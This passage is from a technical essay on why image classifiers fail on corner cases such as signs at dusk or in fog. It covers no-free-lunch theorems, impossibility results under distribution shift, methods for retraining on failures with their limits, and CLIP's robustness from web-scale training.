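Here f is a possible true labelling of all images, and E_A(f, d) is the off-training-set error rate of the classifier that A learns from d. The average gives equal weight to every labelling that agrees with the training set. With k labels, any label predicted for an unseen image is wrong in a fraction 1 − 1/k of these labellings, so every learner has that average error. With ten classes, this error is 90%, the same as guessing.

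Developers normally keep the version of a classifier that does best on held-out images. Wolpert concluded that, averaged over all possible labellings, keeping the worst version would work just as well on the remaining images.

### The textbook theorem and its proof

*Understanding Machine Learning*, a 2014 textbook by Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David, contains a no-free-lunch theorem that does not average over problems. Take any learner for a task with two labels, and let it see m training images, where m is less than half the number of possible images. Then there is a distribution of labelled images with two properties:

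- Some classifier has an error rate of zero on it.
- With probability at least 1/7, the learner returns a classifier with an error rate of at least 1/8.

Every realistic project meets the condition on m, because even at 32 by 32 pixels, the number of possible colour images has 7,399 digits.

To prove the theorem, we take any 2m images, make them equally likely, and label each one by tossing a coin. The learner sees at most m of them in training, so at least half remain unseen. The training set gives no information about the labels of the unseen images, so the learner gets half of those wrong on average. Its expected error rate over all 2m images is therefore at least 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.

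This figure is an average over all the ways the coins could have landed, so at least one labelling gives the learner an expected error of 1/4 or more. That labelling is the hard problem the theorem proves must exist, and a classifier that assigned exactly those labels would make no errors on it.

It remains to turn an average into a probability. Let q be the probability that the learner's error rate is at least 1/8. The error rate cannot exceed 1 in those cases and is below 1/8 in the rest, so

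1/4 ≤ q × 1 + (1 − q) × 1/8

which gives q ≥ 1/7. Elad Hazan's *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) has a version with 1/10 for both the probability and the error rate. The inequality above would allow a probability of 1/6 for an error rate of 1/10, so the exact constants have no special meaning.

The lower bound on the learner's expected error rises as the number of possible images grows. With 100m equally likely images instead of 2m, at least 99% remain unseen, and the expected error is at least 49.5%. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025), a paper on language models, proves a general version in which the expected error can come as close to 1/2 as one likes. It also gives a tighter bound for tasks with three or more labels.

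### A perfect classifier can still exist

The textbook theorem assumes that a perfect classifier exists for the hard problem, so it cannot show that no such classifier exists. It shows that each learner does badly on some problem, which may differ from one learner to the next. A learner that ignored its training set and always returned the right classifier for one of these problems would make no errors on that problem. Gordon Belot writes in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (2020) that every learner fails on some tasks on which other learners succeed.

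For real-world corner cases, an error-free function exists by definition. The fault model includes only images that a person can still recognize, so a function that gives each of these images the label people give it would never produce a corner case. A neural network should be able to approximate this function, because *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI* (2021) restates the universal approximation theorem, by which a large enough network can approximate any continuous function as closely as required.

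Training can fail to find a good classifier even when one exists. *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI* proves that for many problems an accurate and stable network exists, but standard training returns one that is either inaccurate or unstable. A network is unstable if tiny changes to the input can alter the label the network assigns. Because the theorem concerns tiny changes, it does not directly cover dusk or fog.

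Xiao and Beschastnikh's point about randomness does not establish a limit either. Random starting weights and random batches make training results vary from run to run, but they do not force every run to end with errors. One network that Guan constructed fits 10,000 training points perfectly with only 405 neurons, which shows that a network can in principle reach 100% accuracy on its training set. Guan chose the weights by hand, so the example does not show that training would find them.

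The theorem also does not establish the last step of the argument, that an imperfect classifier will unavoidably fail. The same gap exists for language models. Earlier work had proved that any language model gives false answers to infinitely many inputs. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* proves that good enough training data can still make the probability of such answers as small as one likes, because the inputs that cause them may hardly ever occur. The same reasoning applies to images. If a classifier has an error rate of one in a trillion and a fleet of cars photographs ten billion signs, the expected number of errors is 0.01. Nobody has built such a classifier, but the no-free-lunch theorem does not rule it out.

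### Natural labels are not arbitrary

If all labellings of photographs were equally likely, every learner would average 0.1% accuracy on new images from ImageNet's 1,000 classes, but ResNet-50 gets 76.0% right. Test scores would also be useless for predicting which classifiers would do better on other new images. Yet when Recht and Roelofs's team collected a new ImageNet test set, the classifiers that had done better on the old one generally did better again.

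The equal weighting therefore describes photographs badly, at least the kind that people have tested. Ulrike von Luxburg and Bernhard Schölkopf, in *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008), explain that the average includes problems whose labels follow no system at all, and that learning is possible only if one excludes them. Such problems make up most of the average. For example, if ten signs are each photographed in five levels of light and there are two possible labels, there are 2⁵⁰ ways to label the 50 images, or about a million billion, but only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 of them give each sign the same label in every light.

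This makes the theorem a poor explanation of corner cases in particular. Corner cases involve changes that preserve the label, so anyone who uses the term has already ruled out nearly all of the labellings in Wolpert's average. Assuming that the label is preserved can greatly reduce the number of examples a learner needs. If it treats the five levels of light as equivalent, it needs one photograph of each sign, or ten in total. Without that assumption or a similar one, each of the 50 images could have either label until the learner has seen it.

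Wolpert answered the complaint about equal weights in a 2023 reply to the philosopher Gerhard Schurz, stressing that the theorems do not depend on believing that all labellings are equally likely. Loosely speaking, there are as many ways of weighting the labellings under which learner A beats learner B as there are ways under which B beats A. Anyone who prefers A must therefore have some reason to think that the world resembles the weightings that favour it. This is a sound point about justifying a choice of learner, but it does not help the argument about perfect classifiers, because a car maker needs a learner that works on actual roads, not in most imaginable worlds.

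### Simplicity as a general assumption

The Kolmogorov complexity of a set of data is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A random labelling has no program much shorter than a plain list of its labels, so its complexity is high. Goldblum and colleagues (2023) argue that real problems tend to have low complexity and that neural networks favour functions of low complexity too, so the same learner can succeed in many fields.

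Goldblum and colleagues use data compression to argue that real labels follow patterns. If a classifier gives the correct label a probability p, a suitable code can record that label in about −log₂ p bits. With 1,000 equally likely classes, a label takes about 10 bits, but a classifier that gives the correct class a probability of one half reduces this to one bit. The compressed file must also include a description of the classifier. If the total is still much shorter than the uncompressed list of labels, the labels have a pattern that a random labelling would almost never have. They found that network designs meant for images could also compress data from unrelated fields.

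This does not contradict Wolpert's theorem. As *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) explains, a preference for simple functions does not improve average accuracy over all functions, because slightly worse results on the huge number of complex functions cancel the gains on simple ones. Suppose there are 200 images, each with one of two possible labels, and the learner trains on half of them. Of the 2²⁰⁰ labellings, fewer than one in 10³⁶ have a description shorter than 80 bits. A learner could get 90% of the unseen images right on these simple labellings, while its average accuracy on all the others fell below 50% by an amount far too small to measure.

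The reply has two difficulties. No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, and its value can differ between programming languages by up to a constant. A language with a built-in command for one particular labelling would make that labelling look simple, so the choice of language is itself an assumption.

The other difficulty is that a wrong rule can also be simple, and this matters more for corner cases. In the earlier camel example, the rule "sand means camel" fits the training data perfectly and may be much simpler than a rule that recognises camels, in which case a learner that prefers simple rules would choose it. A preference for simple rules helps to explain why classifiers do so well on ordinary test images, but it does not ensure that they rely on the right features.

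### Data and a choice of model

Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply differently, arguing that the theorem assumes a learner that works from data alone. They point out that many standard methods also need a model as an input, meaning a set of candidate functions that the developer selects for the task. Such a method can have a general justification even though no set of candidates suits every task. For example, empirical risk minimisation can be a good rule for choosing among whichever candidates the developer supplies.

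The simplest guarantee of this kind applies to a list of N candidates, at least one of which makes no errors. Suppose the learner picks any candidate that labels all n training images correctly. With probability at least 1 − δ, its true error rate is below ε if

n ≥ (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / ε

This holds because a candidate with an error rate of at least ε labels all n images correctly with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, and there are at most N such candidates. With a single candidate and δ = 5%, the formula gives the rule of three from the previous section.

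Suppose a description of 1,000 bits is enough to single out any candidate, so that N = 2¹⁰⁰⁰. The learner then needs about 69,600 training images for an error rate below 1% with 95% confidence. The formula does not include the number of possible images, so the learner can leave almost all of them unseen. Each bit the developer removes from the description halves the number of candidates and reduces the number of training images needed by about 69.

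The guarantee holds only if at least one candidate is right and the training images are independent draws from the deployment distribution. If the developer chose only candidates that depend on background colour, or collected images only by day, the formula gives no guarantee for use at night.

### What the training data cannot certify

The no-free-lunch argument still shows that a classifier's accuracy on images outside the training data depends on its inductive bias, and that we cannot tell from the data alone whether that bias is right. In the example with four images, the classifier that reads the number and the one that always answers "80" at night give the same answer for every daytime image. Adding a million more daytime images, to the training set or to a held-out test, would not help us choose between them.

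Developers can settle this particular question by photographing the signs at night. But they then have to assume that the result holds on foggy nights, or for signs they did not photograph. Each new set of images tests only some of these assumptions. Building in an invariance through data augmentation does not avoid the problem. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2021) point out in *Generalizing Neural Networks by Reflecting Deviating Data in Production* that augmentation relies on knowing in advance which changes will occur in use.

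Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues (2026) come close to this weaker claim in *Design, framework and benchmark of safety monitors for black-box classifiers*. They call a classifier that never errs "unrealistic to assess" at present, because the input space is so large and results are unpredictable for inputs close to a decision boundary, where the label changes. This is easier to defend than the claim that no such classifier can exist, and it leaves open that a developer might have one but be unable to prove it.

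### Errors that no classifier can avoid

Ambiguous images do set a limit on every classifier, whatever its training. If p(y | x) is the probability that y is the correct label of image x, the best possible answer is the label with the highest probability, and the lowest achievable error rate is

R* = E[1 − max_y p(y | x)]

The Bayes error is the lowest error rate that any classifier can achieve. Suppose that 2% of a camera's images show a speed limit sign so covered in snow that the number is invisible. If 70% of the signs that look like this have a limit of 30 and the rest have a limit of 80, a classifier does best by always answering "30", which is wrong 30% of the time. Its overall error rate therefore can't be lower than 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.6%.

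Khokhar and Zoppi's 2026 paper uses the usual terms for this distinction: aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness and is irreducible, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge and is reducible. More training images can reduce only the epistemic part.

Irreducible error, R*, means that a classifier will make mistakes in use, which the no-free-lunch theorem cannot show. But irreducible error does not explain real-world corner cases. People can read those images, so the correct label has a probability close to one, and the images add almost nothing to R*. A classifier that mislabels a readable sign at dusk is making an avoidable error.

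Even the irreducible error is irreducible only for a given input. The number on a snow-covered sign may be visible in a frame taken from another angle, or a map may include the speed limit. A system that uses this extra information can have a lower error than R* for the single image.

### Impossibility results for learning under shift

Theorems about shift bear more directly on corner cases, because they allow the training and deployment distributions to differ. Ben-David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, studied a learner that gets labelled images from the training distribution and unlabelled images from the deployment distribution. They considered three assumptions:

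- The two distributions of images are similar, as far as the candidate classifiers can tell.
- At least one candidate has a low error rate under both distributions.
- The shift is a covariate shift, so the correct label of a given image is the same in both.

Covariate shift together with only one of the other two assumptions provably does not guarantee success for any learner that has no labelled images from the deployment distribution.

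The two signs show what goes wrong without similarity. Suppose all labelled images come from the day and all unlabelled images from the night. Signs might mean the same at all hours, or "50" and "80" might swap meanings after dark. Both cases satisfy the covariate shift assumption, since each image has a single correct label and no labelled night image contradicts either case. If the candidates include one classifier that always goes by the number and another that swaps the labels at night, then each case also has a candidate that makes no errors.

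The learner receives the same data in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both. Any answer it gives for a night image is right in one world and wrong in the other, so its night error rates in the two worlds add up to 100%. In at least one world, then, it gets at least half of the night images wrong. If 30% of the images in use are night images, its overall error rate in that world is at least 15%, and training on more day images would not lower that minimum.

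Unlike Wolpert's theorem, this argument uses only two possible worlds, but it still depends on treating the second as possible. A developer who knows that signs keep their meaning can rule out the second world and exclude the swapping classifier from the candidates.

A related bound shows how much such knowledge is worth. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains*, proved that for every candidate

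error in use ≤ error in training + D + λ

Both error rates are true error rates, one under the training distribution and one under the distribution in use. Any two candidates disagree with some frequency in training and some frequency in use, and D is the largest difference between these two frequencies for any pair. λ is the lowest sum of the two error rates that a single candidate can reach.

Suppose the training distribution has no night images, but 30% of the images in use are night images. If two of the candidates always agree by day and always disagree at night, D is at least 0.3, and the bound allows an error rate of 30% or more, however well the classifier does by day. Now suppose instead that every candidate has to give a sign the same label by day and at night. Whether two candidates disagree then depends only on the sign, so D is zero if each sign is as common at night as by day.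 If one of these candidates is always right, λ is zero too, and the error in use is no higher than the error in training. The training data are the same in both cases, so the improvement comes entirely from assuming that a sign's label doesn't depend on the light.

When the two distributions overlap, developers can also make better use of the data they have by reweighting it. In the earlier example, night images made up 1% of the pool and 30% of the images in use. Counting each night image 30 times and each day image about 0.7 times makes the average loss over the pool an estimate of the risk in use. This estimate is less precise. By a common formula for weighted samples, 10,000 images weighted in this way give about as much precision as 1,050 unweighted ones. The method also fails for a condition with no images, because there is nothing to weight. Ben-David and Lu's team warn that reweighting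 can improve results on one task and make them much worse on another, even when the training data give no way to tell the two tasks apart.

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) proves a no-free-lunch theorem for detecting unfamiliar images, which a system must do if it is to refuse them instead of misclassifying them. If familiar and unfamiliar images can fall into any separate groups, no detector trained on a fixed amount of data can be guaranteed to work for every possible grouping. Because the proof assumes that unfamiliar images can fall anywhere, it does not rule out a detector for a narrower purpose, such as recognising fog on a camera whose clear images are well known.

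## What retraining on failures repairs and where it stops

When a classifier mislabels traffic signs at dusk, developers usually collect images of signs at dusk and retrain it. This can work very well for a single known condition. Mishra and Lone's three designs, for instance, were far more accurate on night scenes after training on night images than after training on daytime ones. Retraining is less dependable when developers have only a few failures to train on, when later images differ from those failures, or when the update causes errors on images the classifier used to label correctly.

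### From a failure to an updated classifier

To retrain a classifier, developers find images that it gets wrong, label them, add them to the old training set, update the weights, test the new version, and send it to the devices that use it. The new version makes errors of its own, and the process starts again.

Failures are hard to find because a car that mislabels a sign does not have the correct label, so it cannot record the mistake. People can review recorded images, but this takes a lot of work if errors are rare. If a condition appears in 1 of every 10,000 images and the classifier gets 40% of those wrong, reviewers have to check 25,000 random images, on average, to find one such failure, and 25 million to find 1,000. They need to check far fewer if something points to a likely failure, such as the same sign getting different labels in two successive frames.

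When developers mix the failures with old data, the failures can be too rare to have much effect. If developers add 1,000 failures to 50,000 old images, the failures make up about 2% of the new training set. With 100 failures, the share is 0.2%, and images that rare hardly affect the average loss. Developers can repeat the failures or give them more weight, but the network may then learn accidental details of those few pictures. *PatchNAS* (Fang, Li and colleagues), a paper on repairing networks already in use, names both problems as weaknesses of simple retraining.

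Developers usually update the weights by continuing training from the old ones, which is called fine-tuning. Starting again from random weights takes longer. *DeepXplore* reports that training VGG-16, a large network at the time, on ImageNet's 1.2 million images can take up to seven days with one 2017 graphics card.

### Generating failures instead of waiting for them

The DeepXplore program generates failures by comparing several networks that do the same task. It starts from an image that all of them label the same way, for instance as a car, and picks one network at random. It then alters the image so that this network's softmax value for "car" falls while the values from the other networks stay high. The quantity it tries to increase is

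(sum of F_k(x) over the other networks) − λ₁F_j(x) + λ₂f_n(x)

Here F_k(x) is the softmax value that network k gives to the original label, and j is the network picked at random. The last term, f_n(x), is one of the networks' intermediate results that no test image has yet raised above a threshold. Including it makes the search less likely to keep producing the same kind of error. λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the three terms.

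At each step, DeepXplore calculates how this quantity would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker, and adjusts the pixels accordingly. It stops when the networks disagree. Users can restrict the search to changes that might occur in practice. One setting changes every pixel by the same amount to imitate brighter or dimmer light, and another adds small black patches to imitate dirt on a lens. *DeepXplore* reports that changing only the light in 2,000 photographs produced between 1,969 and 1,996 images that exposed a disagreement for each of three ImageNet classifiers.

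The networks label each new image by majority vote, so nobody has to label it by hand. But the label is wrong if most of them make the same mistake, and the search cannot find an error that all of them share. Networks often fail on the same images, as AlexNet, ResNet-50 and Inception-v3 did with Alcorn and colleagues' images of objects in unusual poses.

The retraining experiment in *DeepXplore* used three small networks that classify handwritten digits. Adding 100 generated images to the 60,000 originals and training for five more passes improved average accuracy by 1% to 3% more than adding 100 random or adversarial images. These networks already scored 98.3% to 99.0% on ordinary test digits, so they could not have gained three percentage points there. The comparison therefore probably used harder test images or less well-trained networks. It is also weak evidence about how retraining would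 work on photographs of roads.

DeepTest, which is included in Tian's 2021 thesis *Detect and Repair Errors for DNN-based Software*, needs only one network. It adds rain or fog to driving images, or shifts and distorts them, and combines these changes to activate more of the network. The networks it tests predict a steering angle, so it compares numbers instead of labels. To find errors, it uses a metamorphic relation, a rule about how the outputs for two related inputs should compare. For example, adding fog to an image of a bend should hardly change the steering angle, so a large change counts as an error.

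DeepTest found thousands of errors in three of the best networks from a public self-driving competition, and Tian reports that retraining on the generated images can fix them. This result is encouraging but minimal, since a network can learn to handle the images it trains on and still fail on a different road in real fog.

How many failures developers find to train on also depends on the photograph they start with. In one of Tian's examples, a network labels a photograph of a bird correctly when it is upright, but labels it "airplane" after a rotation of 6 degrees, "cat" after 24 degrees and "dog" after 9 degrees the other way. The network labels another bird correctly at all of these angles, so rotated copies of that photograph give developers no failures to train on.

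### Getting more out of a few failures

Since failures are scarce, some methods use them to decide how to alter the original training images, which are plentiful and already labeled. *Few-Shot Guided Mix for DNN Repairing*, by Ren, Yu and colleagues, describes one such method, FSGMix. Its seven alterations are a contrast adjustment, a rotation, an inversion of bright pixels, and combinations of the three. For each failure, FSGMix searches for a blend of these alterations that makes the network label the picture correctly. It then applies similar blends, chosen at random, to the whole training set.

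Ren and colleagues tested FSGMix on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes. They degraded the 10,000 test images with a random blend of changes from the same set and took the images that the network then got wrong. They used 1,000 of these for the repair and tested it on the rest, so accuracy before the repair was 0%. The repair raised it to 27.2%, compared with 15.4% for simple fine-tuning on the failures and the old data.

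The starting accuracy of zero makes the gains look larger than they are. Random guessing among ten classes would get about 10% of the failures right, so simple fine-tuning achieved little. AugMix, which blends random alterations without using the failures to choose them, reached 26.3%. Learning the blend from the failures added less than one percentage point to that, so most of the benefit came from altering the training images in varied ways.

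*DeepRepair* (Yu, Qi and colleagues, 2020) repairs a network without a fixed description of what went wrong. It uses style transfer, which redraws one picture in the colours and textures of another while keeping its content. A clear photograph of a dog can take on the haze of a foggy photograph that the network got wrong, and it keeps its label because it still shows a dog. DeepRepair sorts the failures into five groups, is more likely to take styles from typical members of each group, and adds the restyled pictures to AugMix's random alterations. The loss function also penalises the network for giving different predictions for an image and its altered copies.

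Yu and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 images with the fifteen corruptions that ImageNet-C uses. They repaired each network for one corruption at a time, using 1,000 failures for each repair, and measured accuracy on the remaining failures. Fang and colleagues later ran DeepRepair and their own method, PatchNAS, with only 100 failures. The table gives the averages over the fifteen corruptions.

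| Network | Before repair | DeepRepair, 1,000 failures | DeepRepair, 100 failures | PatchNAS, 100 failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AllConvNet | 0% | 55% | 31% | 37% |
| DenseNet | 0% | 64% | 32% | 34% |
| WideResNet | 0% | 70% | 32% | 35% |

The number of failures may not explain the whole difference between the two DeepRepair columns. Fang and colleagues trained their original networks following the AugMix paper, so those networks may already have classified the easier corrupted images correctly, leaving only difficult ones to repair. Still, with 100 failures, each method repaired fewer than two in five of the remaining errors.

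In Yu and colleagues' study, the share of failures that the repair corrected ranged from 35% to 80%, depending on the corruption. AllConvNet, for example, mislabelled 28,218 of 50,000 images with one kind of noise before the repair. Excluding the 1,000 failures used to guide the repair, it classified 44% of the images correctly. The repair corrected 55% of the remaining failures. If the repaired network made no new errors, its accuracy would rise to about 75%, leaving a quarter of the noisy images mislabelled.

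With AllConvNet, DeepRepair did better than AugMix on all fifteen corruptions. With WideResNet, the strongest of the three networks, AugMix was slightly or clearly better on at least eight. Using failures to guide retraining may therefore matter less when the network learns well from general alterations.

### Sorting failures by cause

A set of failures may include several problems, some much more common than others. If 900 images show one problem and 100 show another, developers who pick images at random to label will mostly label examples of the first. *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs based on Feature Extraction* (Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues, 2022) describes SAFE, a method that groups failures by likely cause before retraining.

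SAFE passes each failed image through VGG-16, which turns it into 512 numbers describing its shapes and textures. It reduces these to 256, then looks for dense groups of similar images. Engineers look at about five images from each group to work out what the images have in common. SAFE doesn't need access to the weights of the classifier under test, which helps companies that bought theirs from a supplier.

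One of the classifiers in the study sorts pictures of a driver's head into nine positions, such as "turned left" or "looking up". SAFE divided 1,580 of its failures into 20 groups. Some groups showed heads turned so far that one eye was hidden, and others showed heads near the boundary between two positions, a kind of image the training set lacked. From 4,103 new unlabelled images, SAFE selected 154 that resembled the groups of failures, so people had to label fewer than 4% of the new images. The classifier was then retrained on these 154 images and the whole original training set.

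Attaoui and colleagues report improvements of up to 35% over the original versions of six networks. Typical improvements were smaller, and the training and test images for the head classifier came from the same simulator.

SAFE also misses some errors by design. In the head-position test, a group needed at least nine similar images, so SAFE could discard a rarer cause of error as noise. It also leaves out new images that resemble no failure in the test set. Attaoui and colleagues justify this by assuming the test set represents real use. But if the test set contains no snow, SAFE will tend to ignore snowy images in the pool, including those the classifier would get wrong.

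### Whether a repair carries over to other conditions

Developers cannot collect failures from every condition, so the value of retraining depends heavily on how it affects conditions outside the new data. In *Generalisation in Humans and Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos and colleagues (2018) trained networks on distorted images. The networks did better than people on the distortion they had trained on, but very poorly on others. Training on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white, did not make a network robust to uniform noise, which changes every pixel by a random amount, and vice versa.

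A simple example suggests why. Suppose five neighbouring pixels on a grey surface all have the value 100, and salt-and-pepper noise changes the middle one to 255. A network can recover the surface by ignoring any pixel that differs sharply from its neighbours. Uniform noise might change the five values to 80, 115, 95, 130 and 90. No pixel stands out, so that rule fails and the network needs to average the values instead. Training on salt-and-pepper noise does not require it to learn averaging.

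In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) found a similar pattern in data augmentation. Classifiers did better on corrupted test images when the altered training images were more similar to them, as measured by a network's internal features. Several popular augmentation methods became much less effective on new corruptions chosen to be unlike those in ImageNet-C. Some of the progress on ImageNet-C may therefore have come from training images that happened to resemble the test images.

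Other experiments are more encouraging because training on some alterations also reduced errors on others. In *AugMix* (2020), Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues excluded from training any alterations that overlapped with the test corruptions, such as changes in brightness and contrast. Their method still cut the average error on corrupted CIFAR-10 images by more than half. Yu and colleagues found that an AllConvNet repaired for one corruption improved by a similar amount on the others. Ren and colleagues found that repairs with FSGMix carried over less completely. After a repair for one blend of alterations, FSGMix corrected 19% to 23% of the failures from three other blends, compared with 27.2% for the original one. All of these blends came from the same set of options used in training, which made the test easier.

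These results are compatible. A network trained on only one distortion can learn a trick that works for that distortion alone, but no single trick works for the hundreds of random blends that AugMix and DeepRepair use. Developers therefore have a reason to combine new failures with broad augmentation even if they know exactly which condition caused the failures.

Targeted repair may lose its advantage when the failures are of many kinds. Fang and colleagues gave each method failures from all fifteen corruptions at once. On WideResNet, AugMix corrected 34.6% of the remaining failures, PatchNAS 30.3% and DeepRepair 29.9%. But on AllConvNet, PatchNAS corrected 36.9% and AugMix 31.1%.

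A network's behavior in a condition without training images depends on its inductive bias. More computing power or more training on the old failures therefore cannot remove all uncertainty about whether a repair will carry over to that condition.

### How an update can break what worked

Training on new images can erase what a network learned from old ones, because both depend on the same weights. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. The two-pixel classifier from earlier shows how it happens. It computes

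s = 2x₁ − x₂ − 0.5

and answers "A" if s is positive. It labels the image (0.6, 0.4) correctly as "A" but gets the half-brightness version, (0.3, 0.2), wrong with a score of −0.1. It also labels another image, (0.4, 0.4), correctly as "B", again with a score of −0.1.

Suppose developers retrain it only on the dim image. The usual training step raises each weight in proportion to its pixel and raises the constant by the most. A step of suitable size gives

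s = 2.03x₁ − 0.98x₂ − 0.4

After retraining, the dim image scores 0.013 and gets the right label. But the score of the "B" image has risen to 0.02, so the classifier now mislabels it as "A".

The loss was avoidable, because the classifier s = x₁ − 1.2x₂ labels all three images correctly. Keeping the "B" image in the training set would have steered training away from the bad repair. SAFE therefore trains on all the old images as well as the new ones. This takes computing time and requires developers to keep the old data, but it shows that retraining does not, in principle, have to make a classifier forget.

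Even an update that raises average accuracy can break individual images. A negative flip is an image that the old version classified correctly and the new version gets wrong. The negative flip rate is the share of all test images for which

f_old(x) = y and f_new(x) ≠ y

Suppose an update raises accuracy from 90% to 92% on 10,000 test images. The counts could be as follows.

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
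|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 8,700 | 300 | 9,000 |
| Old version wrong | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Total | 9,200 | 800 | 10,000 |

The update corrects errors on 5% of the images and introduces errors on another 3%, raising accuracy from 90% to 92%. Of the 800 errors that remain, 300 are new. A driver who passes one of those 300 signs every day will find the car worse than before, and software that relied on the old answers may also fail. The accuracy figure alone doesn't show these new errors, because correcting 200 images and introducing no errors would also give 92%.

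In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan and colleagues (2021) treat negative flips, where a new network misclassifies images that the old one classified correctly, as a problem separate from the error rate. They train the new network to produce outputs closer to the old one's, with more weight on images that the old one classified correctly. This reduced negative flips, and using a group of networks as the old version reduced them further. Some flips are likely to remain, since two training runs on identical data can produce networks that disagree on some images.

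The repair studies mostly do not measure how many correctly classified images an update breaks. Accuracy on past failures counts only the images that an update fixes, since every image in the test started out wrong. Yu and colleagues also report that accuracy on clean images did not fall after repair, but new errors can offset fixes in that average. If a network is right on 9,300 of 10,000 clean images before and after an update, the update may have fixed 200 images and broken 200 others.

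Developers can count negative flips by running both versions on the same labelled images, but a count of zero does not prove that the update is harmless. By the rule of three, if none of 10,000 independent images flips, the true rate could be as high as 0.03%. At that rate, a fleet that photographs ten million signs a day would make 3,000 new errors each day.

### Testing and redeploying each version

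Retraining changes the model's weights, so developers can no longer rely on test results from the old version. Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026) calculate in *TestifAI* how quickly the amount of testing grows when tests combine several kinds of image change. With six levels of each kind, including no change, three kinds give 216 combinations and four give 1,296. Testing 10,000 images under all 1,296 combinations takes almost 13 million predictions.

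The program TestifAI runs only the combinations with at most two changes, 91 of the 216. It predicts the others with a separate statistical model trained on the measured results, because changes can make each other worse. If the changes acted independently, it could multiply the accuracies for each change. A classifier that is right 90% of the time with blur, 80% with altered contrast and 70% with a change in size would then be right about 50% of the time with all three.

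On five tasks, including traffic-sign recognition, Arif and colleagues report an error of less than 7% in the predicted averages, with 60% to 80% fewer predictions. The error reached 10.9 percentage points in the region where all three changes were strong and no tests had been measured. The method can show where a classifier is weak, but an error that large could easily hide a two-point gain or loss from an update. Developers still need direct tests for conditions that matter to safety.

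Fang and colleagues point out that sending out the new version as a full update interrupts the service while devices replace their networks. Devices in different places may also need different repairs, and each separately retrained network is another version to maintain.

PatchNAS avoids some of this by leaving the original weights unchanged. A small added network, the gate, uses the classifier's intermediate results for each image to estimate whether the classifier will fail. If so, a second small network, the patch, corrects those results before they reach the next layers. Training took less than ten minutes for most of the networks, while many of the other methods took hours. The update contained 8% to 23% as many weights as the original network. Developers could send one patch to cars in the Arctic and another to cars in a rainforest.

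This design also limits negative flips. An image that does not trigger the gate keeps its old label, so a correct label can become wrong only if the image triggers the gate by mistake. But the repair is partial, as the earlier table shows, and failures that do not trigger the gate remain uncorrected.

### Can retraining catch up?

Whether retraining can catch up with corner cases depends on how common the possible conditions are, though researchers who doubt that it can usually point to how many there are. In the earlier example, 1,000 rare conditions together make up 10% of use. Conditions not yet sampled account for 3.7% of use after 10,000 random images and less than 0.07% after 50,000. If one example were enough to repair the errors in each condition, the process would soon be nearly finished.

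Suppose instead that the same 10% consists of a million conditions that each appear in 1 of every 10 million images. After 50,000 images, almost all of these conditions are still missing, and it takes 10 million images to reduce the missing conditions' share to 3.7%. A fleet of 10,000 cars that each photograph 1,000 signs a day could record that many images in one day. But at five seconds per image, a person would need nearly 14,000 hours to check them all, or about seven years of full-time work.

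This limit comes from the effort required, which better ways of picking out likely failures would reduce. Repairs that carry over from one condition to another would also reduce it, because developers would not need an example of every condition. But the experiments with 100 and 1,000 failures suggest that a single example is rarely enough.

Roads also change. Suppose that each year new sign designs, road works and vehicles introduce conditions that make up 1% of use, and that developers need six months to find the resulting errors, retrain the classifier and send out an update. At any time, about 0.5% of use would then involve new conditions that retraining has not yet covered. Cutting the delay to one month would lower this to less than 0.1%. Retraining on failures cannot bring it to zero, because developers can only collect a failure after it has happened.

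## How far web-scale training data closes the gap

Developers can train on enough images from enough sources to cover most conditions from the start, instead of waiting for failures. CLIP, a network that matches images with captions, learned from 400 million images and their accompanying text from the internet. CLIP and similar networks lose much less accuracy than earlier classifiers when images change in natural ways, which is the best evidence against the claim that training cannot cover corner cases.

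### Learning from captions

Labelling images by hand is slow. According to *CLIP*, OpenAI's account of its network of the same name, ImageNet needed more than 25,000 workers to annotate 14 million images. The network avoids this work by learning from text that people had already published with their pictures.

CLIP consists of two networks. One turns an image into a list of numbers, and the other turns a piece of text into a list of the same length. Their similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced CLIP, describes training on batches of N images with their N texts. The loss for image i is

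−log[e^(s_ii/τ) / (e^(s_i1/τ) + e^(s_i2/τ) + … + e^(s_iN/τ))]

Here s_ij is the similarity between image i and text j, and τ controls how much small differences in similarity count. This is the usual loss for a classifier, except that the "classes" are the texts in the current batch. A second loss of the same form trains CLIP to pick the right image for each text. With 32,768 texts to choose from, CLIP has to learn a wide range of objects and their names.

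To classify cats and dogs with CLIP, developers write "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a dog", and the model picks the phrase more similar to the image. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because it needs no labelled examples from the task. Zero-shot CLIP matched the accuracy of the original ResNet-50 on ImageNet without using any of the 1.28 million labelled images that ResNet-50 was trained on. OpenAI warns that the result can depend on how the phrases are worded.

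### Measuring robustness separately from accuracy

A classifier that is better on ordinary images is usually better on shifted ones too, so a high score under shift does not show that it copes well with the shift itself. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, separate the two with a measure called effective robustness:

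ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

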